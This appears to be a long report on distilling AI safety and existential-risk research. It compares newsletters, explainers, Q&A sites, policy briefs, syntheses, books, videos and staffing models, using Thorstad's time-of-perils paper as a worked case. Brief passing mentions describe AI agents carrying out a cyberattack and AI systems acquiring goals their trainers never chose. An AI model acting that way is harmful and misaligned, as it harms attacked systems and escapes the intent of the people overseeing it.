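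Finding a paper's claim includes finding how strongly the author holds it. Thorstad wrote in the 2022 abstract that the time of perils hypothesis "is probably false", but in the later version calls the arguments for it inconclusive. The later claim is weaker, because a hypothesis can be true even if nobody has defended it well. Harris reports the conclusion that we probably don't live in such a time. That fits some of Thorstad's statements, but it is safer to say that the arguments are inconclusive.

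Redoing the calculation with one input changed at a time shows what the claim depends on and can also catch errors in the original. In the accepted draft, Thorstad writes that with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the 10% cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. The draft's table and the formula both give 16; 160 is the figure for a later risk of 0.01%. A distiller who copied the sentence would have made the exception look ten times as strong as it is.

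How much of this to show depends on the reader. *Guest Post* is Thorstad's short version of the paper for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Thorstad sets out the common-sense view that high risk makes prevention more important, then writes that "every word in the previous paragraph is false". The formulas and all three conditions are in notes at the end, so general readers can skip them but suspicious ones can still check them. Even so, a commenter, who later admitted to being half joking, called the phrase "astronomical value of existential risk mitigation" word salad and objected that astronomy had little to do with the matter. Thorstad replied with five definitions, one for each part of the phrase, few of which readers of the Effective Altruism Forum would have needed.

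A worked example is most useful when the result is counterintuitive. Jonas Hallgren thought Harris's summary contained a mistake, because he expected cutting the risk from 20% to 10% to do ten times as much good as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Harris replied that in the first case the risk would return to 20% in the next century and stay there, a condition the summary hadn't stated. Another commenter, titotal, then calculated that the first cut raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.5*v* and the second from 49*v* to 49.5*v*. Both cuts therefore add 0.5*v*, which satisfied Hallgren. Including the arithmetic in the summary might have prevented the confusion.

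An example doesn't have to use symbols. Thorstad includes one without them, suggested by a reviewer, that would have suited a summary well. In it, you face a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, followed by a long and happy life if you survive. It makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive until Monday. If the same daily risk lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time you have. Most people can see from this why the length of the dangerous period matters.

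Few summaries have room for every condition, so a distiller has to decide which ones to keep. A simple test is whether a reader who rejected the condition would also have to reject the conclusion. The assumption of constant risk easily passes this test. So does the gap that Thorstad acknowledges in the footnote on artificial intelligence, which Harris left out. Larks complained that AI was the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. In reply, titotal defended Thorstad's decision to keep the paper to one subject, but came to agree that the argument deserved more than a footnote. titotal also pointed out that an AI system that permanently halved a 20% risk would raise the future's value only from 4*v* to 9*v*. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what could keep the risk as high as 10% per century once a civilisation had built defences against every known danger. Nobody settled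 the question, but it was plainly what these readers most wanted to discuss, and with one more clause in the summary they would have known that Thorstad had left it open.

A version in the style of Malde's bottom lines could keep all of this in about 80 words:

> If every century has the same extinction risk and the same value, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century of human life, however high the risk is. If the risk is high now but will soon become tiny, the same cut is worth far more. Thorstad finds little reason to expect such a drop, but does not examine the argument that artificial intelligence will cause it.

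Authors are good at checking a draft because they will notice if the distiller has added a condition or strengthened a claim. The institute reviewed and approved a later batch of Malde's mini summaries before they appeared, and one author decided that a short summary of their paper would not be appropriate. Authors are less likely to notice what a newcomer needs, as Hallgren's question shows, so it also helps to have an outsider read the draft. Readers still find errors after publication. When one pointed out a mistake, Harris had the version on the institute's website corrected.

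The distiller should work from the paper itself and link to it. Malde used the institute's existing summaries for two of the five mini summaries, which saves time but passes on any errors they contain. The automatic tool passed on an error about Thorstad's argument in this way. Below its single-sentence summary, it listed six key points taken from Harris's post, one of which wrongly gives fast-growing value as part of the time of perils hypothesis. Larks, by contrast, had gone back to the paper and could quote the footnote that the summary omitted.

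## Which formats do organisations use, and what is each good for?

Harris's summary stays close to Thorstad's paper. It follows a single argument, and its readers could go on to read the original. A newsletter covers several papers at once, and a book or video may draw on dozens without naming them where the audience will notice. Formats further from the original research usually reach more people, but their claims are harder to check against it.

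### Digest newsletters

A digest newsletter sends subscribers short summaries of recent research, often weekly. The best known for alignment researchers was the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah started as a PhD student at Berkeley. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah recalls sending the first issue on 9 April 2018 to one other address, a test recipient. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers, and by May 2022 it had over 2,600, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page.

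Shah later distinguished two kinds of summary in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021). An "advertisement" states the problem and the results so readers can decide whether to open the paper. An "explanation" adds the insight that produced the results, with examples and without unexplained jargon, so readers may not need the paper. Over time Shah wrote fewer advertisements and more explanations, and devoted whole issues to a few important topics.

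This change makes the newsletter's statistics hard to interpret. Between 2019 and 2021 the click-through rate fell from 10–15% to about 4%. The list nearly tripled in that time, so the number of people clicking probably stayed at around 100 per issue, while the number opening the email rose from about 450 to 950. A low click rate would be a bad sign for an advertisement, but it may mean that an explanation had already given readers what they needed. Shah suggested this, but also thought that some subscribers had lost interest.

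A newsletter issue needs no upkeep after it goes out, but the newsletter needs new issues on a regular schedule. Shah meant to publish weekly, but the newsletter went fortnightly in the summer of 2019, so a later count found 145 issues instead of the expected 157. Six new contributors helped to restore the weekly schedule. By 2021, though, over half of the nine contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah was producing most of the content. Shah also kept a searchable database of the summaries. He advised busy readers to check it for a summary when they came across a new paper, instead of reading every issue.

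The typical weakness of a digest is selection, because readers can get a lopsided picture of the field even when every summary is accurate. As Shah's views on alignment became firmer, the newsletter covered fewer articles, and Shah chose them partly for how well they fitted those views. Shah acknowledged this, said that other researchers would pick quite a different set, and warned readers not to treat inclusion as a verdict on anyone's work. When a paper seemed unexciting, talking to its authors almost always raised Shah's opinion of it.

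My Podcast Data's page for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the newsletter's audio edition, lists no episode after issue 173, from July 2022. Several publications now do parts of the same job. The Center for AI Safety says its newsletter requires no technical background, and it covers more news than papers. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, July 2026) covered new models from three companies, an open letter about economic disruption, the solution to an old mathematical problem and a new scenario from the AI Futures Project. A month later, *AISN #79* covered a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents and a White House AI evaluation framework that the government had decided not to publish.

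Alignment Research Feed is closer to what Shah called advertisements, with a sentence or two on each new paper or post. Some entries summarise other summaries. One from March 2026 covers an issue of Import AI, Jack Clark's newsletter, and states that the economy of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) "shifts most labor to machines". A reader can't tell whether this is a forecast, an assumption in someone's model or an observation.

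Research organisations also run their own newsletters. Forethought, for example, published an article in November 2026 on why some AI models keep improving when given more computing power for a task. An organisation that explains its own research knows the material well but isn't the best judge of that research's weaknesses. None of these publications quite matches Shah's combination of explaining other people's papers and adding an independent opinion.

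### Long explanatory posts

Long posts, usually on a forum or blog, explain one idea in depth. They suit researchers from neighbouring fields and newcomers, who often need this more than a summary of many ideas. LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials* includes Daniel Eth's five-point explanation of why alignment matters, which takes 13 minutes to read. The introduction to infra-Bayesianism and MIRI's *The Problem* are both longer.

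One person can write one of these posts without a designer or publisher, add as many examples as the idea needs, and correct it the day someone finds a mistake. Readers' comments act as peer review, but an author can't count on getting any. Commenters on Harris's summary found real problems, whereas Eth's post drew two comments on LessWrong.

Posts go out of date as the field changes, because nobody has the job of revising them. Authors change jobs or lose interest, but people keep sharing the link because the explanation is still clear. Newcomers are unlikely to notice that it is outdated.

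### Interactive articles

Some ideas are hard to explain in fixed text because readers need to change a setting themselves to see its effect. For example, the t-SNE method draws data with many dimensions as a flat map, with similar items close together. The user chooses a value called "perplexity", which is roughly the number of neighbours the method uses for each point. Topos Institute points out that an ordinary research paper probably won't explain why its authors used t-SNE or chose their settings. *Distill*'s article *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* lets readers change the perplexity and see how the map changes. They can make clusters appear in random data, and they learn that the size of a cluster may mean nothing.

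Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research established *Distill* in March 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*. The publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen called the launch overhyped and noted that most of the authors worked for Google. But a little over a year later, Distill (2018) reported more than a million unique readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, so researchers were using the articles too. The journal published little, and its editors were content for it to stay small as long as the work was outstanding.

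According to the Topos Institute, each article in the journal Distill needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualisation expert. Volunteer editors supplied much of the expertise that authors lacked. In July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus, which they said they might extend indefinitely, because they were burnt out and thought that running a journal was part of the cause. The journal has not resumed.

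At *Distill*, an editor who had spent weeks helping an author then had to decide whether to reject the article. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship, but accepting would have made them judges of their own work. Their advice also tended to come too late, because authors had already made the basic decisions about an article by the time they submitted it. Editors were among the few people who enjoyed making interactive articles, but critics treated the ones they published in *Distill* as self-promotion. The editors therefore turned down several of their colleagues' articles that they believed readers would have valued. Reviews had also become as slow as those of an ordinary journal, and the editors worried that *Distill*'s existence was discouraging others from starting something better.

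Most of these problems are specific to journals rather than to interactive articles. The editors recommended that authors keep making such articles and publish them on standalone websites, as the researcher David Ha and collaborators had done with *Distill*'s free template. However, self-publishing makes it harder for authors to get credit, because academic search engines favour PDFs in scholarly journals.

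Interactive articles take a lot of work to build and to update. Correcting a sentence in a blog post takes a minute, but correcting a claim in an interactive diagram may mean rewriting its code. Topos Institute proposes a shared library of diagrams that any author could embed in an article. Each diagram could then serve many articles, though someone would first have to build the library. For now, interactive articles make most sense for ideas that many people need and that will not change much, such as a standard statistical method.

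### Question-and-answer sites

AISafety.info, which Rob Miles started, is an interactive list of frequently asked questions about existential risk from AI. It shows a few questions at first and brings up related ones as the reader opens each answer. This is meant to avoid a common problem with such lists, which tend to be either so long that readers can't find their question or so short that they don't answer it.

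The 2023 announcement *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* reported that AISafety.info had 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. Volunteers and paid writing fellows work on the answers in shared documents, and any reader can open these through an edit button beside each answer and leave corrections. At about the same time, in the discussion under the project's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all audiences*, team member Steven Kaas reported 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days. He cautioned that this was little guide to longer-term traffic, since the team had hardly promoted the site.

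The team found it difficult to make one site for everyone from complete beginners to people looking for research projects. One reader, going through the introduction as a beginner would, asked what AI systems had become "increasingly capable" of, and what kind of systems these were. The team agreed that the section needed more explanation. More experienced readers had the opposite complaint. An outsider who admired the material but found the interface "optimized for beginners" sorted the questions into a plain list, *aisafety.info, the Table of Content*.

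Another drawback of letting readers choose their own path is that they may stop anywhere. In its funding application, the team worried about convincing people that AI will be powerful without also convincing them that alignment is hard. A reader who opens two answers and leaves could easily end up believing only that AI will be powerful. A book or a long post can at least put the two points next to each other.

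The order of the questions also affects what readers take away. In AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, the team says that it aims to inform people about extinction risk, not to advocate any particular policy, and that it tries to represent all the major positions when researchers disagree. The home page starts from one side of the debate, though individual answers may be balanced. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page from March 2026 opens with the statements that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction. Visitors who aren't convinced can click on "I need more arguments". In 2023 the team was discussing partnerships in which other groups, including the Campaign for AI Safety, would use the site's answers in social media campaigns.

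The site was still running in 2026. Alignment Research Feed lists a new answer from February, on representation theorems in decision theory, and the March home page offers the chatbot and a three-minute reader survey. Money is a problem, however. According to AISafety.info's undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the site normally spends about $12,000 a month, but a skeleton crew was managing on $6,000. The page showed $395 raised towards a goal of $40,000. A site with hundreds of answers needs constant attention because any of them may go out of date, and donors may find revisions less exciting to fund than something new.

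A wiki lets its readers share this work. In a comment on *Another call for EA distillers*, JP Addison, who admitted to being biased, argued that the EA Forum's wiki was often the best introduction to a concept, but that few people worked on finding the best explanations for it. One reason may be that contributors don't get credit. As Topos Institute notes, readers of a wiki can't easily see who contributed what, whereas a forum post carries its author's name.

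### Audio versions

Audio helps people who have more time to listen than to read. Julian Hazell, who wrote *Another call for EA distillers*, wanted to hear papers on a walk at the end of the day, when he was too tired to read them. Miles recorded the Alignment Newsletter, and the last listed episode runs just under 17 minutes. The two 2026 issues of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter have recordings of about 12 and 18 minutes.

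By 2022 the Nonlinear Library was using text-to-speech software to turn popular forum posts into podcasts. Its main channel published about eight episodes a day, far more than volunteers could have recorded. That was probably also more than most subscribers could listen to, so it offered another channel with one top post a week. Hazell found the service helpful but sometimes struggled to concentrate on the unnatural voice, and preferred human recordings, such as those on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes.

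An audio version keeps the author's words but loses the layout, so listeners can't skim, compare two rows of a table or glance back at a definition. Thorstad's formula for the value of the future is quick to check on the page but nearly useless when read aloud. Recording therefore works best for texts that already work as continuous prose, and a paper that depends on its mathematics needs a new script. If an author corrects the text, the mistake stays in the recording until the author replaces that too.

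### Policy briefs and large syntheses

Officials usually read because they have to make a decision, often by a deadline someone else has set. A policy brief starts from that decision, usually recommends a course of action, and leaves out most of the debate among researchers. Its writer needs to know both what the research found and what the official has the power to do.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, took this approach in a 2024 paper on AI incident reporting. It argued that the UK government lacked a good way to learn of AI failures, and recommended three first steps, including a system for reporting incidents in the government's own use of AI. To show the need, it cited more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014.

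That figure is useful in a meeting, but it also shows the format's weakness. The number of incidents in the news depends on what journalists notice and what counts as an incident, so it can't show how often AI systems fail or whether they are becoming less safe. A research paper would take a page to explain this, but a brief has room for a clause at most, and an official who repeats the number in a speech will probably drop the clause. A new minister or a finished consultation can also make a brief useless overnight, even if the research behind it is still sound.

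A large synthesis can give people who disagree about what to do a common account of the evidence, provided that nobody wrote it to support one side. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) try to do this for general-purpose AI in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The series began after governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the 2026 edition has over 130 pages of main text. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

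More than 30 people wrote the report. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a full draft, as did senior academics and representatives of civil society and industry. The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products the report assesses, but the writing team decided which comments to accept. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience supplied one of the writers and was also among the reviewers, so an organisation can contribute to a synthesis of this kind and still recommend policies in its own briefs.

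Such a careful process has trouble keeping up with AI progress. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were adding shorter "Key Updates" to the annual report. The International AI Safety Report (2025) announced a second update, on risk management and technical safeguards, six weeks after the first. Even so, some findings quickly become outdated. According to the February 2026 report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. By December, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

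Readers can also mistake what a synthesis covers and whose views it represents. The 2026 edition focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition included. An official who treated it as a complete list of AI's harms would miss all four. The press release for the second update describes the project as "backed by over 30 countries", which a hurried reader could take to mean that those countries agree with its findings. In the report, Bengio and colleagues say that the advisory panel gave only technical feedback and that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

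### Trade books

A trade book gives an author several hours of a general reader's attention, enough to build a long argument and answer objections. Of the three best-known books in this area, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) surveys existential risks and estimates the probability of each, while MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* argues for a moral view. The third, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods.

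Such a book can take a large team. MacAskill estimated that contributors to *What We Owe the Future* together did over a decade of full-time work, including almost two years of fact-checking. All three books also come with material for readers who want to check the argument. Ord put long appendices and notes at the back of *The Precipice*, MacAskill posted further notes on a website, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote online supplements to each chapter addressing common questions and objections. This lets the main text stay readable, though most readers will probably never open the rest.

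A weakness of books is that nobody can revise a printed copy. In 2024 Ord revisited the main risks in *The Precipice* and concluded that climate change looked less dangerous than when the book came out and nuclear war more dangerous, but people who had only the book still had the old estimates.

A less obvious weakness is that many people know a book's message only from a review, an interview or the title. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states the conclusion and one condition, but the reasons and the qualification about present methods appear only in the text. Publishers need memorable titles, so an author has less control over the shortest version of the argument in a trade book than in a paper.

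### Explanatory videos

Videos reach people who would never buy such a book. Miles usually talks to the camera about a particular concept or paper. In a 2021 video of about 23 minutes, he explains the main ideas of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a technical paper on how an AI system could end up with goals that its trainers never chose. Rational Animations makes animated films, some of them adapted from essays such as Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". AI in Context, a channel from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, turned *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, into a documentary.

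These three approaches suit different material. A presenter can explain an abstract argument cheaply and build trust over many videos. Animation works well for thought experiments because viewers can see the imaginary situation, but it needs artists as well as a writer. A documentary needs events to narrate, which a scenario supplies but most research papers do not. It can also be expensive. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Marcus Abramovitch, 2025) puts the cost of the AI in Context video at about $126,000, including staff time.

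Viewers follow a video at the speaker's pace, and many leave before the end. One creator told Abramovitch that people watch about 40% of a good 12-minute video on average. If a scriptwriter leaves the conditions on a claim until the last two minutes, most of the audience will miss them. It is safer to give each condition with the claim it limits.

Short clips make this harder, since a clip from an interview may contain only the claim. Abramovitch scored one creator's clips low on how well they conveyed a message for roughly this reason, and the creator disputed the scores. Videos of any length are also awkward to update. YouTube doesn't let creators replace a video and keep the same link, so they usually correct a mistake in the description or a pinned comment, where few viewers will see the correction.

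### One piece of work at several lengths

An organisation can cover the same subject at several lengths, as the International AI Safety Report does. One of its findings is that AI capabilities are "jagged", meaning that a system can succeed at difficult tasks and fail at easier ones. A one-page list of developments since the previous edition mentions this in a sentence, without naming any of the easier tasks. The executive summary, about three pages long, gives examples: counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. A six-page section on current capabilities contains the full discussion.

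The three versions differ more in what they tell readers about the future. The one-page list covers only the past year and has no forecast. The executive summary has a paragraph on how progress could go up to 2030: it could slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. The main text spends about twelve pages on the question, drawing on new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. An official who reads only the one-page list will see a run of rapid gains and no sign that the writers think progress could slow, even if every item on the list is accurate.

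Bengio's team produced all three versions, so it could keep them consistent. Other people often write the short versions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a very long draft report for Open Philanthropy on "biological anchors". She forecast when AI might transform society by comparing the computing power that might be needed to train such a system with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. Shah covered the report in a whole issue of the Alignment Newsletter, for readers who already followed alignment research. In 2021 Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, published a version for general readers on Cold Takes. It reduced the forecast to three probabilities: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

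Each version served readers whom the others would have lost. The newsletter issue suited researchers who wanted to argue with the method, and the blog post suited people who only wanted to know whether the method existed and roughly what it concluded. But in 2022 Cotra moved her own median estimate about ten years earlier, to around 2040, and people who knew only Karnofsky's three numbers had to find this out separately. Publishing at several lengths leaves more versions to update. A short version is less likely to mislead if it gives the date of the long version and links to it, because readers can then at least see how old the numbers are.

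The table compares the formats. The lengths are typical ones, and individual works vary a good deal.

| Format | Main readers | Typical length | Upkeep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest newsletter | Researchers, interested followers | 10–20 minutes an issue | A new issue every week or two | The editor's selection skews the picture |
| Long explanatory post | Newcomers, researchers from nearby fields | 10–40 minutes | Easy, but nobody's job | Goes out of date unnoticed |
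| Interactive article | Students and researchers | One article with working diagrams | Changes may need new code | Expensive, and needs rare skills |
| Question-and-answer site | Beginners with a specific question | A few minutes an answer | Constant, across hundreds of answers | Readers stop partway, and funding is uncertain |
| Audio version | People with little time to read | As long as the text takes to read aloud | New recording after each correction | Loses tables, formulas and skimming |
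| Policy brief | Officials facing a decision | A few pages | New brief when the decision changes | Little room for limits on the evidence |
| Large synthesis | Governments and their advisers | Over 100 pages, plus summaries | New edition each year, with updates | Slow compared with its subject |
| Trade book | General readers | Several hours | New edition or separate update | Many people know only the title |
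| Explanatory video | General public | 5–30 minutes | Almost impossible after release | Viewers leave before the conditions |

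## Who does the work, and how is it organised?

Organisations have given the job of writing these newsletters, answers and scripts to the researchers themselves, specialist distillers, communications staff and beginners. The less the writer knows about the research, the more someone else, usually a busy researcher, has to check.

### Staffing arrangements

Researchers who explain their own work, as Thorstad did on the Practical Ethics blog, need no briefing, and their usual salary or grant covers the time. But often nobody else checks the explanation against the research, and authors may not notice a missing step because they fill it in automatically. Writing the explanation also delays their next result.

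*Call For Distillers* describes two roles that would take over some of this work. One is the adjunct distiller, who works with one researcher or small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking about and why. Wentworth's example is Mark Xu, who worked with the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano and wrote up some of their ideas. An adjunct saves the researcher time and can speed up the research by coming up with examples while the ideas are still forming. The researcher can also correct the adjunct's mistakes. Pay would most naturally come from the team's budget, so the hard part is finding a team that wants an adjunct. Wentworth advises would-be adjuncts to ask, perhaps after distilling some of the researcher's published work as a sample.

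An independent distiller works alone from published research and chooses what to explain, as Miles does in his videos. Wentworth thought this role was easier to start in, because anyone can distil a few papers and show the results to a funder. The possible funders he named were the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk, and the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed seven months later along with the FTX cryptocurrency exchange.

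An independent distiller's accuracy depends partly on whether the original author will read a draft, which uses some of the time that distillation is meant to save. One volunteer who distilled a post by Wentworth estimated that the process took about two hours of someone else's time, apparently Wentworth's. The volunteer was unhappy with the result and concluded that it would be better to distil the work of researchers who write less clearly, such as Christiano. They also suspected that many of the best distillations would come from talking to researchers about ideas they are too busy to write down. An independent distiller who did that would work much like an adjunct.

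An organisation's communications staff explain their colleagues' findings, so those colleagues can check each text. A fellowship pays several people to write for a few months under an editor or mentor, usually with an outside funder's money. Contests and courses are open to beginners, most of whom earn nothing.

| Arrangement | Who checks accuracy | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher explains own work | The author, then readers | The researcher's employer or grant |
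| Adjunct distiller | The researcher or team | The team, or a grant |
| Independent distiller | The original author, if willing | Grants and donations |
| Communications employee | Research colleagues | The organisation |
| Paid fellowship | Editors or mentors | An outside funder |
| Contest or course | Judges, facilitators or other students | A prize sponsor, and entrants with their own time |

### Experts and newcomers

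Wentworth expected a few skills to be scarce. Distillers need to invent intuitive examples while reading or discussing a mathematical argument, find its core story, and write or draw well enough to convey it. They also have to do most of the work of communicating with both the researcher and the reader, so that neither has to put in much effort. An adjunct must be able to write decent things quickly and often, without too much perfectionism. An independent distiller must manage without help. One reader suggested looking for technical writers who had worked on complicated software, since they already do much of this for a living.

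*Research Debt* sets a higher bar for distillers, ruling out "less skilled non-experts". Olah and Carter rank the distiller alongside the theoretician, the experimentalist and the research engineer.

The counterargument is that experts forget what was hard. A LessWrong exchange about *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the technical paper that Miles turned into a video, is an example. A newcomer had started out by writing a distillation of its first part. Another user replied that the paper was itself a distillation, because it pulled together ideas that many people in alignment were already using, and called it one of the most valuable so far. This surprised the newcomer, who had found every sentence heavy at first but months later found the same text much easier to read.

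Newcomers can see difficulties that experts miss, but only for a while, so they would do well to write down what confuses them in their first few weeks. They may still not know what a confusing sentence ought to say. A commenter on *Another call for EA distillers* proposed that newcomers write and a senior researcher check for errors, which takes much less time than writing the piece. This seems sensible for introductory material but is riskier for a technical paper, because a quick read is more likely to catch a false statement than a missing condition, as the summaries of Thorstad's paper showed.

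Writers need to understand both the subject and their readers. A reader of *How to get people to produce more great exposition* (2022) pointed out that writers who don't understand the subject can produce explanations that are very popular but misleading. Writers who don't understand beginners produce texts that experts admire but beginners can't follow. The first failure is more dangerous because funders will see popularity as success.

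### What followed the 2022 call

The student contest at Berkeley was the quickest response to Wentworth's post. It drew 48 entries from 26 universities. Five judges who worked on alignment shared the marking, with two scoring each entry. They gave points for depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility, and could add as many as they liked for an unexpected strength. To correct for harsh and generous judges, the organisers divided each score by that judge's average. Accuracy was not a separate criterion, though judges could mark down a misreading under depth of understanding.

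Adam Khoja of Berkeley won with a distillation of Wentworth's "selection theorems", a research programme on what kinds of agent tend to emerge from processes such as evolution and training. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with a piece on small changes to images that fool many image classifiers. The organisers also gave six prizes of $500 and nine of $250.

The main organiser estimated that the contest took 130 to 150 hours of work, or about three hours per entry. She judged it mainly as a way to find people, and by that standard it did well. Most of the Berkeley entrants had never been in touch with the student group, and people running events asked for the winners' details. Wentworth thought the winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, which made the contest's best distiller a promising candidate for research instead.

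Jonas Hallgren set up a course with Callum McDougall, one of the $500 winners. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) describes a six-week trial for three to five groups, each with a facilitator and three or four participants. Participants would spend two weeks working out what makes a distillation useful, one week learning how to understand difficult material and two weeks writing. In the last week they would compare the result with their original ideas. The organisers said they weren't sure what made a distillation great, and they had already rebuilt the course from scratch on Wentworth's advice. One applicant thought it still had too much theory at the start, and wanted to write something short in the first week, get feedback and revise it. That criticism seems right, since participants who finish their first piece in week five have no time to apply what they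 learned to a second.

*How to get people to produce more great exposition* gives a broader reason to doubt these efforts. It argues that calls and contests assume people can already explain things well and only need encouragement or money. If almost nobody can do it reliably, and it is hard to learn alone, encouragement and money will mostly produce mediocre explanations. Mentors could help, but each can teach only a few people, and their knowledge tends not to spread further. The post therefore recommends studying explanation as a science, to find techniques that anyone could learn. It compares explanation to mathematical proof, which bright school students do badly until they take a course.

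Wentworth broadly agreed, and said his call had been worth writing mainly because it took little effort. He made one good point in favour of funding, which is that great explainers should be unusually easy for funders to spot, because their work is public and people outside the subject can judge much of it. Readers may wrongly think they have understood, but they can test themselves by using what they learned. Another commenter thought most alignment distillations, including many of their own, had taught the writer something but were useless to almost everyone else. The later LessWrong reviewer who complained of a "Distillation Wave" reached much the same conclusion, and pointed out that adding distillation to SERI MATS had not automatically produced dedicated distillers either.

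### Paying people to write for a few months

AISafety.info's first fellowship, in 2023, paid up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work, or about $14 an hour for a 40-hour week. The second ran from July to October 2023 with the same pay and at least five places. Kaas (2023), in *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon*, explained how the team would choose the fellows. Applicants spent three days writing answers and helping others with theirs, then ranked the people they would most like to work with. The four best entries won between $100 and $1,000, and one serious entry drawn at random won $200.

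This is a better test of whether someone can do the work than a contest is, because editors spend much of their time improving other people's drafts. The team also wanted beginners. In *Join AISafety.info's Writing & Editing Hackathon*, the invitation to a later event, it told them that they didn't need much technical knowledge, since some questions were for readers who had never heard of AI safety. Other editors then reviewed the drafts, and Miles had the final say on quality. When the team announced the site in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, it first asked readers to point out factual and logical errors, especially ones that were not obvious, and it invited specialists to advise on their own subjects.

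Manifund's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* reports that fellowships were funded by about $46,000 from the charity Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and about $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. By the end of the second fellowship, the FAQ site had 280 live answers, which works out to roughly $360 per answer. That figure is only a rough guide, because volunteers wrote part of the material and the fellows also worked on hundreds of drafts.

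The team planned a third fellowship, and another funder, Lightspeed Grants, had offered $75,000 for it. But the plans depended on money and volunteers' time, and the fellowships seem to have stopped for lack of money. When AISafety.info later appealed for $40,000, it said this would keep the project going for only three or four months. It promised a better chatbot, videos, translations and more articles, but did not mention fellows. Some funding still came in. According to *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, the fund gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that helps to maintain the site. The grant paid for the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time staff to look after the digital infrastructure of about 15 projects, so it could keep the site online without paying anyone to write for it.

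Dovetail, a small research group, works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave. It treated explanation as part of training researchers. Its fellowship, which began in late 2024, had four fellows, three chosen from 14 applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $60,000, and the fellows earned $25 an hour. In about 1,000 hours of work they produced four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers.

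Dovetail's leader encouraged fellows to write explainers because most research lacks a good explanation, and because researchers who try to write one find out exactly what they don't understand. The leader accepted that this took time away from new results but thought it had been worth it so far. The leader also admitted to being unable to keep up with four separate technical projects, so the fellows probably had less expert checking than the arrangement suggests. A Discord server with a few outside researchers supplied some of the missing feedback.

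It also took about three months to bring people up to speed in agent foundations, the full planned length of the fellowship. Partly for that reason, the leader extended it by four months. Three months may be enough for fellows to answer beginners' questions well, but a fellowship of that length could end just as they are ready to begin work on harder research.

### What 31 interviews found

Communications employees are more common than fellows, but outsiders know less about how they work. The best evidence comes from a study, also funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, that interviewed 31 representatives of organisations in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Most of these organisations worked mainly on AI, though the sample covered the full range of existential risks. The questions covered communication in general, including publicity and work with legislators as well as explaining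 research.

The interviewer promised confidentiality so that people would speak freely, and published no breakdown of the organisations by size, place or subject because the community is small enough for readers to guess which ones took part. Interviewees could comment on the final draft. These steps probably made them more candid, but nobody else can check the findings or tell whether a problem affects large institutes or groups of three people. The interviewer also reports findings as "many" or "some" more often than as counts.

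Only a minority of the organisations had a well-developed communication strategy. When asked whom they were trying to reach, many gave answers like "reasonably intelligent, reasonably well-educated adults". Such answers are little help to a distiller, who needs to know which terms readers have met and what decision they face. Organisations with clear overall goals tended to describe their audiences more precisely, but the study did not measure whether those audiences understood anything better.

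Some organisations left communication to untrained staff whose main job was something else, or asked new hires to divide their time among several roles. Others used contractors; some of these organisations were very satisfied, while others found that choosing and briefing each new contractor took too much staff time. Many wanted to hold focus groups or run surveys before publishing, and to follow up afterwards, but said they lacked the money, time or people. Instead, many asked friends and relatives outside the field to read their drafts. This takes little time or money and can catch jargon, but it usually won't show how a legislator's adviser would understand the text.

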